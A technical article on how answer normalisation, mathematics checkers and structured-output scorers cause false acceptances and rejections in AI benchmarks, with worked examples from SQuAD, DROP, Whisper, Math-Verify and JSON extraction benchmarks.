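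The first two steps probably helped because ontology developers follow naming conventions. Two names for the same concept often contain the same words in a different format, and the format carries little meaning. Qiang and colleagues assume that these steps add true matches and no false ones, in which case precision has to rise. "The Fed" is a counterexample, but the assumption seems close to true for names of this kind. The last two steps delete words and endings, and in a name of two or three words, a deleted word or ending may be all that distinguishes the name from that of another concept.

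The typical result partly reflects a small group of ontologies on one subject, because the Conference track supplies 24 of the 49 alignments. Stemming's effect also varies by language. Stanford NLP reports that in search experiments, stemming brought quite large gains for languages with many word endings, such as Finnish, German and Spanish, but for English it helped some queries and hurt others about equally.

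### When a looser step pays

Whether a step is worth its errors depends on the measure. Suppose a matcher returns $TP$ true matches and $FP$ false ones, and the reference alignment has $N$ correspondences. A looser step adds $\Delta TP$ true matches and $\Delta FP$ false ones, and removes none, because an added step can only merge groups. The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision and the precision of the additions. It rises only if the additions are more precise than the existing matches:

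$$\frac{\Delta TP}{\Delta FP} > \frac{TP}{FP}.$$

The condition for F1 is weaker. Precision is $TP/(TP+FP)$ and recall is $TP/N$, and putting these into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + N}.$$

The looser step adds $2\,\Delta TP$ to the top of this fraction and $\Delta TP + \Delta FP$ to the bottom. A fraction grows if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so F1 rises if

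$$\frac{\Delta TP}{\Delta TP + \Delta FP} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the precision of the added matches, so a step raises F1 if that precision is more than half the current F1. Since F1 is at most 1, any step whose added matches are right more than half the time will raise it.

Suppose a matcher returns 80 true and 20 false matches against a reference of 100, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. A stemmer then adds five true matches and five false ones. Half of the additions are true, which is below the 80% needed to maintain precision but above the 40% needed to maintain F1. Precision falls to 0.77 (85 out of 110), while recall rises to 0.85 and F1 to 0.81. Looking only at F1 would hide the 25% increase in false matches. If these were verdicts on a model's answers, the model would now get credit for 110 correct answers when it had given 100.

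The conditions for raising precision and for raising F1 differ most when the existing matches are very precise. The simple string baseline on the Anatomy track has a precision of 0.997 and an F1 of 0.77. A further step would have to add more than 330 true matches for every false one to raise precision, but it would raise F1 if more than about 38% of its additions were true.

Qiang and colleagues give the first condition for both measures, but it is sufficient, not necessary, for F1 to rise. This slip makes their finding look weaker than it is. F1 fell on most alignments after the last two steps, and it can fall only if fewer than half of the added matches are true.

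The factor of one half is a known property of F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed that a classifier with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by accepting every case whose probability is above half of that best F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) contains a short derivation. Tuning a grader for F1 will therefore make it accept some answers that are more likely wrong than right. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier that can't tell the cases apart at all gets its best F1 by accepting everything.

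As a result, F1 can be nearly useless for testing a grader on a strong model's answers. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a grader that accepted every answer would have an F1 of 0.90, the same to two decimal places as containment, even though it would accept all 26 wrong answers and containment accepted only two.

A step that lowers precision can still make sense if something later removes the false matches. Qiang and colleagues argue this for ontology matching, where a person can delete a false match more easily than find a missing one. They also tried using language models to remove the false matches. An automatic benchmark doesn't have this later check unless the evaluator adds one.

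### Finding bad merges in advance

Qiang and colleagues also devised a way to find bad merges without a reference alignment. It relies on the convention that an ontology doesn't contain duplicate names. If two different names from the same ontology become identical after preprocessing, the preprocessing has probably destroyed a real distinction. Their algorithm collects the words responsible and protects them:

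1. Within each ontology, run every name through the pipeline and find pairs of different names with the same result. For example, "was_a_member_of" and "has_members" both become "member".
2. Put the words that the two names don't share on a reserved list. Here these are "was", "a", "member", "of", "has" and "members".
3. Remove from the list any word that the pipeline leaves unchanged anyway, in this case "member".
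4. Run the pipeline on both ontologies again, but skip the reserved words.

The two names now become "was a member of" and "has members". The list of reserved words also keeps other names distinct, including ones that weren't used to create it. The original pipeline would reduce both "has_a_steering_committee" and "was_a_steering_committee_of" to "steer committe" (stems are often not real words). With the reserved words, they become "has a steer committe" and "was a steer committe of".

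On most of the 49 alignments, this repair raised the precision and F1 of the last two steps, but it lowered recall slightly on a few. One likely cause of the lost recall is that reserved words apply everywhere, so once "members" is on the list, "has_members" in one ontology no longer matches "has_member" in the other. The lists had fewer than ten reserved words per hundred names, and proportionally fewer for large ontologies.

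An evaluator can adapt the first step to check a benchmark before testing any model. They normalise every distinct reference answer and look for collisions, where two or more answers become identical. Unlike the names in an ontology, reference answers to different questions may be two spellings of the same thing, so a person has to judge whether each collision is correct, as with "USA" and "U.S.A.", or a mistake, as with "1.5" and "15".

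The check is stronger for questions that began as multiple choice, like the MMLU-Pro questions that Chandak and colleagues converted, because each comes with options that the benchmark's makers marked as wrong. If the normaliser merges the correct option with a wrong one, either the normaliser or the question is faulty.

The evaluator can fix a harmful collision by exempting the words or characters involved, as the reserved list does, or by leaving the text unchanged and storing a list of accepted variants with each reference. Stanford NLP describes similar lists for search engines and notes that they can work in only one direction. For example, a search for "windows" can return pages about the Windows operating system, while a search for "window" does not.

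The check can only find collisions between answers in the benchmark. If "1.5" is a reference answer and "15" isn't, the check will miss that collision, but a model can still answer "15". The evaluator should therefore also check some made-up near misses, such as each number without its sign or decimal point.

### The convention in question answering

The most familiar normaliser for short answers fails this check in several places. It goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, in which both metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides a copy of the official scoring script. The script lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, deletes the three articles and tidies the spaces, in that order. It does no stemming and removes no other stop words, so it stays close to the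 steps that helped in ontology matching. Even so, the code merges these answers:

| Reference | Wrong response that matches | What both become |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| -5 | 5 | 5 |
| C++ | C# | c |
| hepatitis A | hepatitis | hepatitis |
| A (a blood group) | no response at all | nothing |

In the last row, neither text has any words left after normalisation. SQuAD's second metric, token F1, is zero whenever the two texts share no words, so a model that correctly answers "A" gets full marks for exact match and zero for token F1.

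The script also causes false rejections. It deletes hyphens without leaving a space, so "twenty-one" becomes "twentyone" and doesn't match "twenty one". It deletes only basic keyboard punctuation, so "50-140 cm" loses its hyphen but "50–140 cm" keeps its longer dash, and the two don't match.

These faults probably do little harm on SQuAD itself, because the early systems copied their answers from the passage and could only answer "15" if the passage contained that number. The risk is greater when a benchmark uses the same script for answers that a model writes freely.

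The scorer for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, avoids some of these problems by choosing its rules according to the reference. In the code on Hugging Face, it compares answers numerically when the reference is a number, so "-5" and "5" remain different. For other single answers, it lowercases the text and deletes all punctuation and spaces, so "sea gull" matches "seagull". It keeps punctuation in lists, so it can distinguish C++ from C# in a list of languages but not when either is the whole answer. It doesn't remove articles, so it rejects "the Beatles" if the reference is "Beatles".

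Some tasks call for lighter normalisation. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, had models copy course names and grades out of university transcripts. They lowercased the text, trimmed spaces at both ends and put numbers into one format, but deliberately kept the documents' spacing errors and wrong characters in the references. A model that corrects a typing error in a course name gets that row wrong. Marking the row wrong is defensible if the task is faithful copying, but would be a false rejection in a test of knowledge.

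### Errors caused by the text around an answer

A collision check tests answers in isolation, but models surround their answers with other text. Largely because of this, Hugging Face removed the DROP benchmark from its public ranking of open models. In DROP, a model reads a passage and then counts, sorts or calculates with facts from it. *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the post that explains the decision, dates from the time of models such as Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B. Most models had a token F1 below 10 out of 100 on DROP, even if they did well on the ranking's other tests.

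One cause was a fault in the normaliser. In the post's example, a model correctly answered "10", then started a new line and invented another passage. The normaliser first split the text at spaces and hyphens, but not at line breaks, so "10" remained attached to the word "Passage". It then put numbers into a standard form, which changed the reference from "10" to "10.0" but left the model's "10" unchanged because the attached word kept it from being recognised as a number. A later rule separated "10" from "Passage", but the numbers had already been converted, so the grader compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match. Every correct number directly before a line break failed the same way. Splitting at all kinds of whitespace in the first step would have prevented this.

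The other cause was the rule that ended each response at the first full stop. It cut "12.25" down to "12", so no model got a correct result on a question with a decimal answer. Better models were also more likely to give a short answer and then imitate the format of the prompt. When a model did this, its response continued until the first full stop, and the extra words lowered its token F1.

Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and recalculated the scores, which then agreed well with the models' other results. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and a full correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. The ranking's software had followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so the company decided to remove the benchmark until somebody wrote a new version of the scorer.

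*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint makes models ignore good evidence. In one run with synthetic data, the scorer marked 154 of 400 responses correct without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong hint, an apparent drop of 38.5 percentage points. But all 800 responses contained the right answer. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the scorer treated the marker as part of the answer. Deleting the marker brought both groups to 100%. Models added the marker more often when they had seen the hint, so the scoring error made it look as if the hint had led them to ignore good evidence.

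Evaluators can catch some of these faults before they test a model. The benchmark *norregel* (2026), which covers dated figures in Norwegian law, tested its scorer on 49 unusual answer formats and 800 synthetic answers, and the scorer classified all of them as expected. The scorer also accepted all the reference answers, 916 on the main questions and 400 on a further set, when they were submitted as if a model had written them.

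A good test of normalisation puts each reference into the kind of text that models produce, with a line break, a source marker, a unit or another sentence after it. Submitting the bare references would not have exposed the fault in DROP, because "10" by itself normalises correctly. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an AI review of 12 responses marked wrong found that six gave the right number with a unit, as in "115 students".

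### Normalisation can change which model wins

Speech recognition offers some of the clearest measurements of how much normalisation matters. The standard measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average rate of 21.83% on the raw text. Lowercasing alone reduced this to 18.15%, removing punctuation alone to 15.48%, and both together to 11.29%, so nearly half of the apparent errors were differences in capitals and punctuation. Further replacements, such as those in the normaliser for OpenAI's Whisper models, reduced the rate to 10.16%.

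*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) shows that some models gain more from normalisation than others, which affects comparisons between them. The table gives the word error rates of two versions of Whisper on recordings of pilots.

| Normaliser | Turbo | Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.20% | 68.49% |
| Numbers only | 62.18% | 59.76% |
| Basic | 49.49% | 52.23% |
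| English | 48.88% | 52.08% |

Large is better with no normalisation or with only numbers normalised, and Turbo is better with the other two settings. Turbo probably made more of its errors in capitals and punctuation, which the basic normaliser ignores. If so, the better model depends on whether the user cares about capitals and punctuation.

A normaliser can also favour the model its developers were working with. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, raises this concern about its own normaliser and compares it with one that another group wrote independently. The two had similar effects on most datasets, but on three, Whisper's normaliser reduced the error rates of Whisper models significantly more than those of other models. Two of the three have many contractions in their references, and the third has many numbers.

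Many other developers have since adopted Whisper's normaliser, including for the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), users often overlook that the normaliser does only basic normalisation for languages other than English. Ignoring the difference between numbers written as words and as digits can change word error rates by up to 2%, enough to make a comparison between systems misleading.

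In some languages, the basic version makes different words identical. It puts a space in place of every character that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes as a mark. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) explains that these marks include the vowel signs of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other languages. The Hindi words "ka" and "ki" differ only in their vowel signs, so they become the same, and confusing them does not affect the score. A collision check on a Hindi word list would find thousands of such pairs.

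### A normaliser that reads the structure

Most of these rules delete something, and Stanford NLP observes that only deletion rules are easy to write. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses harder rules for references to German statutes. Its software works out the structure of a reference and then writes it out in full. For example, "§ 312 f. BGB" means section 312 of the Civil Code and the one after it, so the software outputs "§ 312 BGB" and "§ 313 BGB". It also expands abbreviations, such as "S." for "Satz" (sentence).

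On 2,944 hand-annotated references, this normalisation raised F1 for four of the five parts of a reference. F1 for sentence numbers rose the most, from 91.45% to 99.60%, and 94 of the 104 references containing "S." went from wrong to right. F1 for the section or article number fell slightly, from 99.83% to 99.80%. Darji and colleagues then generated 19,826 variants of the references with different spacing, line breaks and markers, and none of these made a correct result wrong.

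They also tested whether the software could group different spellings of the same reference, using 84,477 spellings from German court decisions. Lowercasing and tidying spaces found only 0.2% of the pairs that belonged together. The full normaliser found 99.0%, with no false matches.

The software could match so many written forms of a citation without merging different provisions because legal citations have a fixed grammar. It identifies which number is the section and which is the sentence, and keeps both. Most answers in ordinary language have no such grammar, though dates, chemical formulas and many identifiers do.

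The grouping result somewhat overstates performance, because Darji and colleagues labelled the correct groups with a separate set of rules that kept only simple references to a single provision. The software also found the right legal text for 94.5% of the 433 references they checked by hand, many of which came from more complicated citations. Most of the failures came from looking up the text, but one was a normalisation error in which the software read "Nr. 4a", an item with its own number, as letter a of item 4.

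## Checking numbers and formulas by rule

Mathematical notation has a grammar, so a program can parse an answer and calculate with it. For example, a program that reads "1/2" as a division gets 0.5. Developers use rule-based mathematics checkers that work this way to score benchmarks and to reward correct answers during training.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

Suppose the reference is 1/3 and a model ends its solution with `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`. This is LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac` produces a fraction and `\boxed` draws a box around the final answer. A typical checker works as follows:

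1. It looks for the final answer. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the documentation of a widely used checker, describes a list of search patterns ordered from the most specific to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the program tries the last match first, and it keeps the first match that it can parse. Here it extracts `\frac{12}{36}`.
2. It parses the answer into a form that algebra software can use, in this case 12 divided by 36.
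3. It compares the two answers as text. "12/36" and "1/3" differ, so it continues.
4. It compares what the answers mean. Both fractions equal 0.333..., so the checker accepts the response. If the answers contain variables, it checks that their difference simplifies to zero, as it does for $\frac{1-p^2}{3}$ and $\frac{-p^2+1}{3}$.

Sets, intervals and matrices each need their own comparison rule. Simplifying a complicated formula can be very slow, so checkers usually have a time limit.

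### Failures at each stage

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists mistakes by the checker previously used for the company's public ranking of open models. The checker's answer extractor was written for solutions that ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When one model instead wrote "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9, the extractor found no answer.

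Other answers got through extraction but failed at parsing. The old checker could not read "100%", and it read the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ as just 0. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar fault they found while choosing a checker for training their models. The Qwen2.5 checker's parser dropped the exponent from $a^2$ and returned $a$. If only the response goes through such a parser, the checker rejects a correct $a^2$. If the reference goes through it as well, $a$, $a^2$ and $a^3$ all become the same answer, so the checker accepts a wrong power. They ruled out this checker and another, PRIME, which sometimes stalled. They chose Math-Verify, but had to put the reference in a box before parsing it, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

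A checker can parse two answers correctly and still compare them incorrectly. The old leaderboard checker rejected 0.333333 as a match for 1/3 because it didn't allow for rounding. It also rejected "k = 1" as a match for "1".

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected false rejections by having DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept about 226,000 boxed answers that the PRIME checker had rejected. Two language models reviewed these answers and agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. They sorted the false rejections into seven classes, with 31 finer types. The table gives an example of each class.

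| Class | Reference | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | $(-\infty, -5)$ | $k < -5$ |
| Equivalent expressions | $2^{-2/3}$ | $1/\sqrt[3]{4}$ |
| Form of a number | $10^3$ | 1000 |
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Symbols | P(x) | p(x) |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Parsing does little to help with differences in language, because an answer such as "odd" can't be parsed as a formula.

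Some of the examples are debatable. The taxonomy treats P and p as equivalent, though a problem may use them for different functions, and it counts 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%. A strict rule would reject both answers, so part of the 38.5% depends on how strict the rule should be.

The 38.5% is also a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right, and a checker rejects all 100 wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It then rejects 145 answers, and 45 of them (31%) are correct. So a checker can have high recall even when a large share of its rejections are mistakes.

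### Precision and recall on mathematics and science

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured recall directly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets, collected two responses to each problem, and had GPT-4o label every response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the recall of three checkers on responses from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last row reports a separate test on questions from general science and other subjects, such as finance.

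| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets and at least 0.98 on general science. These figures would be somewhat lower for a model that makes more mistakes, but they support the view that rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

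VERL mainly compares strings, while the other two checkers parse LaTeX. Parsing raised recall by 3 to 10 percentage points on the mathematics datasets and by more on general science. All three checkers still missed at least 40% of the correct science answers, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those answers being more varied and less structured.

Matching some of the missed answers to the reference requires context as well as algebra. In one of their examples, the question asks for an angle, the reference is $\pi/4$ and the model answers 45°. A checker that ignores the question and the degree sign would compare 0.785 with 45.

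Recall also fell as the models being graded got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged only 0.92 on the two long-reasoning models and was higher on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. A rule-based checker therefore tends to understate a strong model's lead. A common remedy is to have a language model recheck only the rejected answers.

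### Rescoring a public ranking

Replacing a poor checker can change a ranking considerably. In February 2025, Hugging Face announced that it had used Math-Verify to rescore the MATH-Hard answers of all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard. MATH-Hard has 1,324 difficult school and university problems. After rescoring, models were credited with solving 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points.

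The gains were very uneven. DeepSeek models nearly tripled their scores because they usually box their answers, which the old extractor couldn't read. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Algebra had the largest average gain, 8.27 points, probably because many of its answers are sets or matrices. Some models gained almost 90 points on one of the two algebra subsets. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed substantially, and Nvidia's AceMath models now lead. In the overall ranking, which combines several tests, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

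The old scores were therefore partly a test of whether models copied the required closing sentence.

Hugging Face supports its claim that Math-Verify is the most accurate checker by comparing scores on the MATH dataset: 13.3% with Math-Verify, 12.9% with Qwen's checker and 8.0% with an older one. A higher score doesn't by itself prove that a checker is more accurate, since the checker may just accept more wrong answers. The precision measured by Huang and colleagues is better evidence that most of the additional accepted answers were correct.

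### An audit using certified rewrites

The labels in the studies so far came from language models or people, and both make mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids labels by rewriting a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which only prints a larger fraction. If a checker rejects the rewrite, it has made a false rejection. To test for false acceptances, the method changes the meaning instead, for example by adding 1 to a number, so that the answer is certain to be wrong.

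Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 references, including 2,000 invented to cover rare forms such as sets, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is claimed to handle. For example, a program with no claimed support for extracting answers was not penalized for rejecting a boxed one. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each configuration accepted.

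| Checker | Rewrites | Accepted | Verdict returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade: text, then number, then algebra | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a result on identical inputs, but the second column shows that the inputs differed. The string normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but these rejections weren't counted because those forms are outside its stated scope. The audit also reports rejection rates for the excluded forms, so we can recalculate acceptance over all 31,266 rewrites. The choice of checker still matters a great deal on this measure, but the string normaliser, the simplest program, is no longer the best. It and the cascade both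 accept about 87%, Math-Verify with LaTeX stays at 80%, and Math-Verify with plain expressions falls to about 42%.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. In earlier guidance, Hugging Face blamed LaTeX parsing, which is much harder to fix than trailing punctuation, for a checker accepting only about 94% of its own reference answers.

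The cascade instead failed by crashing or running out of time, which happened on 12.7% of the rewrites. It correctly accepted all the others. An evaluation would normally count a crash as a wrong answer, so Xin recommends separately reporting how often a checker returns a verdict. Otherwise, a checker that crashes on every set would appear never to accept a wrong one.

These percentages don't measure how many correct model answers a checker would accept, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. For example, a checker that rejects answers ending in a full stop won't penalize a model that never adds one. Math-Verify's much higher recall in the study by Huang and colleagues suggests that real responses are easier to match than the rewrites. The audit also didn't test Math-Verify as most people would use it. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the default, but Hugging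 Face says the default extracts both LaTeX and plain expressions, and recommends this combination for model responses.

### Why the cascade accepts answers that are off by one

The audit also tested wrong answers that differed from a whole-number reference by exactly 1. Three of the configurations rejected all of them. When the reference was below 10,000, the cascade rejected all 1,081 answers for which it returned a verdict, but when the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted all 206.

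This follows from the cascade's *relative tolerance*, which allows an error proportional to the size of the reference. It accepts a response $x$ for a reference $a$ if

$$|x - a| \le \tau\,|a|, \qquad \tau = 10^{-4}.$$

If the response is off by one, the left-hand side is 1, so the checker accepts it when

$$|a| \ge \frac{1}{\tau} = 10{,}000.$$

More generally, it accepts an error of size $d$ once the reference reaches $d/\tau$, so an error of 10 passes from 100,000 upwards.

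Such errors can come from real mistakes in reasoning. There are 40,320 ways to arrange eight books on a shelf. If the question is how many of these differ from the current order, the answer is 40,319, and a model that fails to exclude the current order answers 40,320. The cascade would accept that answer, along with every other whole number within 4 of the reference.

The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers overall, but this rate depends only on how many of the references were large. It would be zero on a benchmark of small numbers and 100% on a benchmark of large ones. Code published by inclusionAI, which develops training software, includes a comment cautioning that relative tolerance significantly affects results on GSM-Hard, a dataset of school word problems with unusually large numbers.

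### Choosing and publishing the settings

For counts and other whole numbers, the safest tolerance is zero. Measurements and rounded decimals need some allowance, but a relative tolerance doesn't work when the reference is 0, because it then accepts only exactly 0 and rejects a harmless rounding error such as $10^{-17}$. An *absolute tolerance* allows the same error for every reference, which is too generous for very small ones. The charge of an electron is about $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs, so a checker with an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would accept 0 as correct.

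Some checkers combine relative and absolute tolerances. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, which documents a university research group's checker, lists a relative tolerance of $10^{-9}$ and an absolute tolerance of $10^{-8}$, plus a looser relative tolerance of $10^{-3}$ for percentages. If meeting either tolerance is enough, as in Python's standard comparison function, such a checker rejects off-by-one answers for counts up to about a billion but accepts 0 for the charge of an electron in coulombs. No single setting suits every question, so a benchmark that mixes counts with physical quantities should store a tolerance with each reference answer.

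The evaluator must also decide how to handle units. Math-Verify turns "10 cm" into 10. A checker that strips units from both answers will accept "10 m" for "10 cm" and reject "180 minutes" for "3 hours", so the question should name the unit. Math-Verify also turns 10% into 0.1, so the evaluator should check whether it accepts "10%" when the reference is stored as 10.

Notation for sets and intervals can be ambiguous. "(1, 2)" may be an ordered pair or all the numbers between 1 and 2. Even when the meaning is clear, the checker may treat the reference and the response differently. If the reference is the inequality $1 < x < 2$, Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality. Swapping the reference and the response in the code can therefore change the verdict. Hugging Face added this rule on purpose, because a model asked to solve an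 inequality could otherwise just repeat the question. However, the rule also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities, like the $k < -5$ in Xu and colleagues' taxonomy. Evaluators can switch it off, which makes sense when the question doesn't already contain the answer in that form.

Readers can't work out these choices from a score. In the audit, Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted all 326 answers that Xin had rewritten in scientific notation, while the plain configuration and the string normaliser accepted none. Xin recommends publishing the checker's name and version, its extraction settings and the version of the parsing software it runs on. The tolerance and the time limit should be published too. Some updates matter little, as when He and colleagues noticed only trivial differences between versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 of Math-Verify, but nobody can check this for a score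 published without a version number.

Evaluators should also keep the raw responses. In a July 2024 forum post, *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM*, invalid-access pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72% on the leaderboard's mathematics test. In a later post, *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, MaziyarPanahi gives the same model's score as 31%. Leaderboard staff replied that they had found a parsing fault and updated every model's score. They had kept the responses, so they only needed to extract the answers again and recalculate the averages.

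## Comparing records, tables and graphs part by part

A formula checker compares one answer with one reference, but many tasks require a model to produce a whole record. For example, a company might use a model to read an invoice and return its number, supplier, total and items in a form that a database can store. The usual format is JSON, in which a record consists of named fields, and each field holds text, a number, a list or another record. A *schema* lists the fields that a record may have and the type of each. A table is represented as a list of records, one per row.

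To score such an output, a grader first checks that it is valid JSON and fits the schema. It then breaks the output into single values, pairs list items with those in the reference, compares the values and combines the verdicts. The evaluator chooses how to do each step, and together these choices can change a score a great deal.

### One invoice under three rules

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) flattens every record into *paths* and values. A path gives the location of a value, so `items.0.name` points to the name of the first item (counting starts at 0). The table shows the paths and values for a made-up invoice. The model has swapped the two items, left out the empty order number, written the supplier's name differently and added an item that isn't on the invoice. "Null" is JSON's marker for an empty value.

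| Path | Reference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| number | INV-204 | INV-204 |
| supplier | Acme Ltd | Acme Limited |
| order_number | null | (missing) |
| total | 120 | 120 |
| items.0.name | paper | toner |
| items.0.quantity | 10 | 2 |
| items.1.name | toner | paper |
| items.1.quantity | 2 | 10 |
| items.2.name | (no such item) | staples |
| items.2.quantity | (no such item) | 5 |

Here are three reasonable ways to score it:

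1. Compare items by position, require identical values, count a missing field as wrong, and report the share of reference values that the response got right. Only the invoice number and the total match, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25.
2. Pair each item with its best counterpart, treat a missing field as null, and report F1. Seven values now match, all except the supplier. The reference has 8 values and the response has 10, counting the missing order number as a null, so F1 is $2 \times 7 / (8 + 10)$, or 0.78.
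3. Do the same, but give each field its own comparison, so that "Ltd" matches "Limited" in a company name. All eight reference values match and F1 rises to 16/18, or 0.89. The staples keep it below 1.

The best rule depends on how the record will be used. If the company's payment software looks up suppliers by their exact names, "Acme Limited" is an error and the third rule is too lenient.

### Checking the format first

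Many scorers give a response no credit if it isn't valid JSON or doesn't fit the schema. This makes sense if the output goes straight into a database that would reject it, but it means a response with a stray comma scores the same as one with every value wrong.

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, had six models extract records from 35 PDF documents, including company reports, loan agreements and CVs. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. The models got 72.9% of the fields right in the valid outputs but 4.6% overall, because every field in an invalid output counted as wrong. Of the 103 failures, 31 had an extra comma before a closing bracket, which a more tolerant parser could have accepted. Another 20 happened because Anthropic's service didn't take PDFs of more than 100 pages. These failures are poor evidence of how well the models read documents,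 but 72.9% isn't a fair estimate of that either, since the valid outputs came mostly from the easier tasks.

The effect can be even larger for small models. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from US government forms. Qwen3-VL 2B got 34.2% of the values right overall, but 91.5% on the forms where it followed the required format. In many of the other cases, it read the values correctly but wrapped them in pieces of the schema, so they weren't in the places the scorer checked.

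Model providers offer a mode that forces the output to fit a schema. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their test in this mode, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because all the providers rejected the schema for CVs. So evaluators can't assume that this mode will prevent format failures, and they should report the share of valid outputs separately from the accuracy of the values.

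The Structured Output Benchmark has a second format check that is easy to overlook. On text documents, it gives no credit for values unless the response's set of paths has an F1 of at least 0.95 against the reference's set. If a response leaves out one of $n$ values and adds none, its path F1 is

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1},$$

which reaches 0.95 only when $n$ is at least 11. In any smaller record, one missing value therefore reduces the score to zero, even if everything else is perfect. The invoice response has a path F1 of 0.82, so its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.

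### Pairing the items of a list

Singh and colleagues deliberately compare lists by position because order is part of the task for lists such as timelines or the turns in a conversation. The drawback is that one early mistake displaces everything after it. If a model skips the first of 50 rows and copies the other 49 perfectly, none of those 49 lines up with its counterpart. Singh and colleagues accept that their rule is too harsh on lists whose order has no meaning, and suggest marking which lists are ordered.

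Several benchmarks use the Hungarian algorithm to match items in lists without a meaningful order. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) built one of these benchmarks, *ExtractBench*, from 370 business documents. It is unrelated to the other benchmark of the same name. The algorithm starts from a table with a row for each reference item and a column for each response item. Each cell contains the number of fields on which the two items disagree. The algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the fewest disagreements in total.

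Suppose an invoice lists 10 packs of paper at £3 and 10 packs at £4. The model returns 10 packs at £4, followed by 5 packs at £3. The costs are:

| | Response: 10 at £4 | Response: 5 at £3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: 10 at £3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference: 10 at £4 | 0 | 2 |

A simpler scorer might go down the reference list and match each item to the closest remaining response. It could pair the first reference with the first response, since both responses are equally close, but the remaining pair would then have two errors, for a total of three. The Hungarian algorithm picks the other pairing, which has only one error, a wrong quantity.

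Ontology matchers use the same method. *Shiva*, a matching system described in 2014, scores the similarity of every pair of elements from two ontologies and then applies the Hungarian algorithm to choose the best pairs.

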